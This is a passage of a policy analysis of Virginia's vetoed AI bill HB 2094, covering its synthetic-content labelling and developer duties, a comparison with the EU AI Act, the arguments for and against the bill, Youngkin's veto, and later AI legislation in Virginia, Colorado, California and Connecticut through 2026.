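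A system that rejects loan applicants without human review and writes the rejection letters would have been high-risk because it makes lending decisions, and generative because it produces text. The letters would have been exempt because they are only text. If the lender also had the system read the decision aloud in a synthetic voice, the text exemption would not have applied to the recording, and the developer might have had to make it identifiable. A separate exemption for banks could have covered many lenders and their suppliers.

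Suppose a vendor sells a lifelike synthetic recruiter that interviews applicants by video and decides who is hired. The system would have been high-risk if job applicants count as consumers, which is the better reading, and it generates video and audio that could mislead a reasonable person. The vendor could have tried to rely on the exclusion for chatbots, but a recruiter that makes hiring decisions does more than inform people and answer their questions. The vendor would therefore have had to make the recruiter's face and voice identifiable as synthetic.

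Even here the benefit to applicants would have been modest, because a separate provision required the employer to tell them that it was using an AI system by the time the interview began. The watermark would have been more useful to someone who saw a recording later. If a court had treated each unmarked interview as a violation, the vendor could have faced penalties of up to $5 million for 5,000 interviews, even if the violations were not wilful.

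If the vendor instead designed the recruiter only to conduct interviews and left every hiring decision to a manager, the system would probably not have been high-risk. The vendor would then have had no duty to identify the same face and voice as AI-generated. Human review is a sensible test for a law on automated decisions, but it has little to do with whether a video is deceptive.

### Maldonado's other bills on synthetic content

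Maldonado had a separate bill on identifying AI-generated content, so the gap for image generators may have been less of an oversight than it appears. A January draft of HB 2121, the Virginia General Assembly's *Digital Content Authenticity and Transparency Act* (2025), would have covered every developer of a generative system offered to consumers in Virginia. Developers would have had to attach provenance data to wholly synthetic content, naming the company whose system made it, and give the public a tool for reading the data. Online services would have had to retain any provenance data they received. According to VPAP, which lists the bill as "killed", the introduced version would also have required cameras and other capture devices to include a provenance tool by default.

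Youngkin signed another of her bills, HB 2124, on the same day he vetoed HB 2094. It targeted people who misuse synthetic content, and it did not require developers to label anything. The Virginia General Assembly's *Virginia House Bill HB2124* (2025) extended the state's defamation and insulting-words laws to realistic but false AI depictions of a person. It also made using such content to commit fraud a separate misdemeanour and allowed the person depicted to sue for damages.

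The final clause of HB 2124 prevented these provisions from taking effect unless the General Assembly enacted them again in 2026, although the Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025) announced that the bill "will become the law of the land". The provisions do not appear to have taken effect. As of 19 August 2026, the Code of Virginia's *Action for insulting words* still has the old one-sentence law, which does not mention synthetic content, and its history lists no amendment after 1977.

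A provision of HB 2124 that did not need re-enactment directed the attorney general to convene a work group. According to the Virginia Office of the Attorney General's *Synthetic Digital Content Workgroup Report per Chapter 407 Enactment Clause 2* (2026), experts told the group that it is still difficult to determine reliably whether media is synthetic, and prosecutors would almost certainly have needed expert testimony to prove it. The new offence would also have added little to a sentence where the underlying fraud was already a felony. Watermarks could make it easier to obtain evidence that media is synthetic, but HB 2094 would seldom have helped, because a fraudster could use an ordinary image or voice generator that the bill did not cover.

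### Comparison with the EU's AI Act

CSIS concludes that the drafters of HB 2094 "clearly appear to have cribbed" from the EU's labelling rules. Comparing the bill with Article 50 of the AI Act, which Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces from the EU's official database, makes the borrowing obvious. The exceptions differ more than CSIS suggests when it calls them very similar.

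Article 50 of the EU AI Act differs from HB 2094 most in scope. It requires providers, the EU's term for developers, to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format, whether or not the system is high-risk. It would cover both the image generator and the loan system's letters. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, whereas HB 2094 set no standard for how well a signal had to work.

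Under the EU AI Act, a deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose the text's origin, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility, or the law authorises the use for fighting crime. Separately, the provider of the writing tool must mark its output, even when a newspaper's editor has reviewed the article. CSIS treats the exemption for such text as common to both laws, but only HB 2094 would have exempted it from both marking and disclosure.

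The EU and Virginia exemptions for editing are more alike, but their wording differs. The EU exempts systems that do not substantially alter input data "provided by the deployer", such as a tool that brightens a photograph a company has uploaded. HB 2094 referred to data provided by the *developer*, starting with the introduced version. This was probably a mistake, since developers do not normally supply the photographs their customers edit. It might not have mattered much, because the exemption for standard editing would often have applied instead, and the duty covered only substantial modifications. Unlike HB 2094, the EU also withholds the exemption from edits that change the input's meaning, so a small edit that reverses what a recording appears to show would need a mark.

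The EU AI Act and HB 2094 use almost the same wording for art and satire but apply it to different companies. The EU rule limits how a deployer must disclose a deepfake, but it doesn't limit the provider's duty to mark AI-generated content. Virginia's rule would have limited the developer's own duty. CSIS is right about the crime exemption and mostly right about editing, but wrong about public-interest text.

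### Labelling laws in late 2026

The EU's marking duty now applies to both old and new systems. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems placed on the market from 2 August 2026 had to comply immediately, while providers of older ones had until 2 December. The European Commission has issued guidelines, and companies can sign a voluntary code of practice. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the guidelines are not binding and that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

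California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, passed in 2024 and covers generative systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. It requires their providers to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible one, and offer a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large online platforms from 2027 and for makers of cameras and other recording devices from 2028. Like HB 2094, the act leaves out pure text, but it covers a popular image generator whether or not anyone uses it to make decisions about people.

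## The objections, the veto and what followed

### The case for the bill

The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that testified for Maldonado's AI bills, argued that HB 2094 would make companies' obligations clear. Andrews reports that its analyst, Adam Cappio, wrote that companies could tell what compliance required because the bill named the NIST and ISO frameworks. This is only partly right, since neither framework sets a threshold that a product can pass or fail. Cappio also conceded that the bill might shift too many obligations from developers to deployers.

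In *Victory in Virginia*, the coalition's Jai Jaisimha praised a clause that would have let companies reuse assessments completed under an equivalent law in another state. He said it would reduce redundant paperwork and reporting. The clause would mainly have helped deployers, who would have had to complete the impact assessments, though the coalition expected developers to benefit.

The best argument for the developer duties is that developers have information their customers lack. Supporters made this argument only in general terms, by appealing to transparency. A landlord who buys a scoring model cannot see how the vendor tested it or which applicants it scores badly. Requiring the vendor to write this down costs less than having every customer investigate, and many customers could not find out however much they spent.

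Some businesses came to support the bill. Representatives of Verizon and the Broadband Association of Virginia told the Senate technology committee that they supported the amended version, from which legislators had removed the provisions on distributors, integrators and the training-data summary. Maldonado later told Fisher Phillips that she had worked with chambers of commerce and nonprofits on provisions that seemed too onerous. These included audits, which she said too few people know how to perform on AI systems.

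### Objections from business

On 19 February 2025, the day the Senate passed the bill, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), a national business lobby, wrote to Youngkin asking him to veto it. The Chamber argued that legislators should regulate AI only where existing law falls short, and that the General Assembly had never checked whether existing law did. It also objected that the bill did not fit with the Virginia Human Rights Act, the state's general anti-discrimination statute.

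The letter does not identify a conflicting provision. HB 2094 covered only *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so existing discrimination law would have determined what was wrongful. The overlap was in enforcement, because one biased refusal could have led to both a claim by the applicant under existing law and a separate case by the attorney general.

The R Street Institute (2025), a think tank that favours light regulation, sent its own letter a day later, arguing that civil rights and consumer protection laws could already deal with algorithmic discrimination and that legislators should fill gaps as they found them. This argument is stronger against the duty of care than against the requirement to provide documents. Existing law may let a rejected applicant sue the landlord, but it does not generally require the vendor to tell the landlord about the model's weaknesses beforehand.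 A large landlord could demand this information in its contract, while a small one might have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

R Street also called the harms speculative and the technology largely undeveloped, though lenders, landlords and employers already use scoring software. CSIS made nearly the opposite complaint, that the bill defined AI loosely enough to cover decades-old techniques.

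R Street's warning about "frivolous litigation" was overstated, since the bill created no private right of action, as Steptoe's *Virginia High Risk AI Bill Vetoed* notes. Plaintiffs could still have cited the act in negligence suits, an indirect risk that Alston & Bird had identified. Legislators could have added a sentence to rule this out but did not.

R Street's comparison with European regulation is weaker still. CSIS found that the bill borrowed several concepts from the EU's AI Act but few of its burdens. The bill was about 6,000 words long, while the EU act is almost 90,000. CSIS counted two obligations for developers in the Virginia bill and ten in the EU act, which also sets nine requirements for each high-risk system and fines of up to €15 million for breaching high-risk obligations.

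The Chamber's objection about small businesses was stronger. It pointed out that Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act has explicit relief for them and that HB 2094 had none. A two-person startup selling tenant scores would have had to give its customers the same documents as a multinational. The closest the bill came to relief was requiring the attorney general to consider a company's size when deciding whether to offer it time to cure a violation.

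The Chamber's statistics are less helpful. The Chamber reported that 98% of small businesses use tools with some form of AI, but that category can include spam filters and other software that the bill excluded by name. The figure doesn't show how many small businesses use AI to decide who gets a job or an apartment, or how many sell software that does.

Brianna January, government relations director at Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that it is often hard to tell whether discrimination comes from the training data or from the person who signs off on the decision. That is true of many systems, but HB 2094 mostly did not cover decisions that a person had meaningfully considered. For the decisions it did cover, a record of the developer's own tests would have made the cause easier to find.

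### Where the cost estimates came from

Adam Kovacevich, the chief executive of Chamber of Progress, gave the largest estimate. In an opinion piece for Cardinal News, a Virginia news site, he wrote that compliance could cost the state's "AI stakeholders" $290 million. He credited an analysis by his organisation but did not explain its method, define "stakeholders" or say whether the cost would recur every year.

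In the same piece, Kovacevich valued Virginia's AI sector at $1.71 billion, so $290 million would be about 17% of the sector's value. A cost that high is hard to believe for AI companies' documents and assessments alone, but more plausible if the total includes businesses in other sectors that would have been deployers.

Kovacevich added that each model update would trigger further costs. For developers this was generally wrong, because they would have had to revise their documents only after an intentional and substantial modification, and a routine update would not usually have counted as one.

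After the veto, National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025) put the cost to AI developers at nearly $30 million, about a tenth of Kovacevich's figure, and attributed the estimate to unnamed "industry analysts". The smaller figure could be the developers' share of the same total, a separate estimate, or a misplaced decimal point, and neither article gives a breakdown that would show which. If it is the developers' share, about nine-tenths of the cost would have fallen on other businesses.

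In January 2025, before the Senate narrowed the bill, Caleb Taylor of the Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025) warned that a small business could pay between $10,000 and $500,000 a year, and that a large corporation might pay more than $10 million.

*R Street Testimony in Opposition to VA HB 2094* argued that perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford to comply. It cited a state fiscal analysis that estimated the bill would require at least three new officers, but the government would pay for them, not developers.

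None of these figures is good evidence of what the developer duties would have cost. The cost would have depended largely on what a company already did. A vendor that already tested its models and wrote proper manuals would have paid mainly for legal review and editing, while one that had never tested for bias would have had to start testing or give its customers a document that made the omission obvious.

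### The objection from consumer advocates

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), by contrast, opposed the bill because it considered it too weak. EPIC objected that the bill covered only systems intended for automated consequential decisions and exempted much of insurance and health care. In *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), published the day after the veto, EPIC law fellow Kara Williams said she was "pleased to see it vetoed" and urged other states not to copy the bill's loopholes.

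The bill's text supports much of this criticism, because a vendor might have escaped every developer duty just by including a human-review clause in the contract. But EPIC went too far in calling the bill "almost meaningless in practice". A vendor that openly sold automatic rejections to landlords would have had trouble finding an exemption, and the attorney general could have penalised it for failing to supply the documents.

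EPIC and the Transparency Coalition also disagreed about whether a weak law was better than none. EPIC hoped to work on a stronger bill the following year. In *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill*, Jaisimha told Andrews that transparency was essential for society to trust AI, and the coalition considered the bill's provisions a good foundation for later rules. Virginia has not passed a stronger bill since, so the coalition's position looks better in hindsight, at least for consumers in Virginia.

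### Youngkin's reasons

Youngkin explained his decision in the Governor of Virginia's *Governor's Veto* (2025), a message of about a page. He gave four main reasons:

- Existing laws already protect consumers and govern discrimination, privacy, data use and libel.
- The bill's "rigid framework" did not allow for how quickly AI changes.
- The burden would be especially heavy for smaller firms and startups without large legal departments.
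- The bill would harm job creation, investment and the availability of new technology in Virginia.

Youngkin gave no cost estimate. He also pointed to Executive Order 30, his 2024 order on AI in state government, and to the expert task force it set up. The order applies to companies that supply AI to state agencies, as the National Law Review article explains, but not to a vendor that sells only to private landlords.

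"Rigid" is a poor description of the developer duties. They required no specific test or error rate, and they allowed companies to rely on the latest version of several frameworks. The list of required documents was fixed, but what those documents contained could change with the technology.

The small-business argument is the strongest of the four, although it applies more to deployers, who are the developers' customers, than to developers. CSIS counts three obligations for deployers and two for developers, and notes that deployers are usually smaller and know less about AI. The count is crude, since one obligation can be far more work than another, but the deployers' obligations included an impact assessment for each system, notices to consumers and an appeals process. CSIS illustrates the burden with a public school trying to follow ISO/IEC 42001. A small private landlord is a better example,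 because the bill did not apply to government bodies and so probably would not have covered a public school.

This weakens Youngkin's claim that the bill would stifle the AI industry, because businesses that only use AI would have had to do much of the work. It also complicates the case for sparing small firms. Removing the developer duties would have helped startups that sell AI but made compliance harder for the small businesses that buy it, which would have needed the vendor's documents to complete their own assessments.

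Andrews notes that Youngkin could have returned the bill with amendments instead of vetoing it, and Maldonado had told colleagues in February that she was open to more changes. An exemption for small companies would have answered one of his main objections, though not his view that existing law was enough.

CSIS attributes the veto to "the state's Republican majority" and the Trump administration's opposition to regulation. It is mistaken about the majority, because Democrats controlled both chambers of the General Assembly in 2025. The administration's influence is plausible but hard to prove. Youngkin did not mention federal policy, but he warned of "stifling the AI industry as it is taking off", which closely resembles a line from a speech by Vice President JD Vance that R Street had quoted to Youngkin a month earlier.

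An override needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers, but the bill had passed by two votes in the Senate and six in the final House vote. The House sustained the veto on 2 April 2025, according to VPAP, and that ended the bill.

### Virginia's 2026 session

Democrats won full control of Virginia's government in November 2025. In an interview that month, Maldonado told Fisher Phillips that she would reintroduce a scaled-back HB 2094 that covered only health care and included some form of impact assessment. It is unclear whether she filed it. Her best-known AI bill of 2026, HB 635, was about companion chatbots.

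She was also a patron of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 713* (2026), the Fostering Access, Innovation, and Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence Act. A Senate bill with the same title, SB 365, took a different approach from HB 2094. *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026), a set of meeting papers from the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, summarises what it would have done. It would have required developers of base AI models to disclose certain information in their terms of service, and limited the defences available to a company accused of causing harm with AI. The disclosures would have gone directly to users, and would have been required whether or not anyone intended the model for consequential decisions.

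Legislators dropped most of the session's AI bills or held them over to 2027, as VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) reports. Delegate Cliff Hayes, a Democrat who chairs the House technology committee, required that no AI bill cost the state a significant amount or conflict with either the Consumer Data Protection Act or an executive order that President Trump had issued in late 2025.

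Trump's order called for a national AI standard and a task force that could sue states over laws it considered too burdensome. It also directed the commerce secretary to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. Virginia's allocation was close to $1.5 billion, and the legislators whose bills failed mainly blamed the risk of losing it.

The order left states free to regulate some subjects, including child safety, so Maldonado at first thought her chatbot bill was safe. She became less confident after the White House warned Utah about a bill that also concerned children. A new version of HB 2094 would have been more exposed, because it could not have been presented as a child-safety measure.

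Federal pressure was only one cause. Hayes told VPM News that many of the bills were premature and technically unsound, and that being first "is not always the greatest thing" for a state. Senator Stella Pekarsky, who sponsored SB 365, disagreed with this caution, saying legislators could not work "from a position of fear". Maldonado expected no progress that year but hoped for some soon.

Legislators did order a study related to one of the ideas dropped from HB 2094. The commission had until 1 November 2026 to report on whether Virginia should create a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems. Maldonado had told Fisher Phillips that the state needed such capacity before it could require audits. However, the study concerned personal injury and property damage rather than discrimination.

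### Plans for 2027

Youngkin's successor, Abigail Spanberger, has taken a harsher tone with AI companies. Her *Executive Order 22 (2026)* created a task force to respond to risks "being foisted on Virginians" by such companies. Tsipursky (2026), in *Virginia's New AI Task Force Should Address How Much Authority*, dates the order to 18 September and lists job losses among the task force's subjects.

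In October, legislators approved priorities for regulating chatbots, focusing on child safety, parental controls and mental health (Thompson, 2026, *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots*). A few days later the legislature's audit commission, JLARC, published recommendations on AI. It had been told to review other states' laws and identify areas outside government that might need regulation. Several lawmakers from Southwest Virginia expect action in the 2027 session (Dickens, 2026, *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI's use within state government*). Hayes went further and said Virginia will regulate AI that year (Kutner, 2026, *Delegate*).

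Chatbot legislation is therefore the most likely to advance in 2027. None of these plans includes a commitment to revive HB 2094's duties for developers of high-risk systems.

### Colorado's replacement and other states

Colorado's 2024 act, the model for much of HB 2094, never took effect either. Legislators first postponed it from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued over the act, and enforcement was still suspended in October (Mills, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, 2026). The state had meanwhile repealed and replaced the act on 14 May with SB 26-189 (LawFuel, *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act*, 2026). The new law, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

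PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from regulating the technology to regulating its results. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the new act narrower than the old one. The new act is still broader than HB 2094 in an important way, because it covers technology that processes personal data to "make, guide or assist" a consequential decision, provided the output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor. In the tenant-scoring example, that could include Landlord B, whose manager reads every application but considers the score. It also covers some decisions about prices and terms, which Virginia's legislators had removed from HB 2094.

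Colorado's deployers must tell consumers that they use such technology. After an adverse decision, they must also explain what part it played and let the consumer ask them to correct inaccurate personal data. These duties also affect developers, because a landlord, for example, can explain a score only if the vendor has explained it first. The act has no exemption for small organisations.

Two of HB 2094's opponents are now arguing over Colorado's rules. Jordan Crenshaw, who signed the U.S. Chamber's letter to Youngkin, asked Colorado to wait at least twelve months after publishing its final rules before applying them. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind later enforcement. He also asked the state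 to publish a quantitative estimate of compliance costs. Such an estimate would have been useful in Virginia too. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

California's regulations on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. Like HB 2094, they apply only where a system largely replaces human judgement, but they define human involvement more precisely. A reviewer must understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The regulations also exempt companies below certain revenue and data thresholds, the kind of relief the Chamber wanted in Virginia. The duties Zweifel-Keegan describes, such as giving notice and offering either an opt-out or a human appeal, fall on businesses that use the technology.

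Connecticut's new AI act began to apply on 1 October 2026. Mills highlights its rule that employers must disclose whether AI played a part in certain layoffs, a duty on employers rather than developers. As of early December 2026, no state appears to require developers of high-risk systems both to meet a general duty of care and to give customers a set of documents, as HB 2094 would have.
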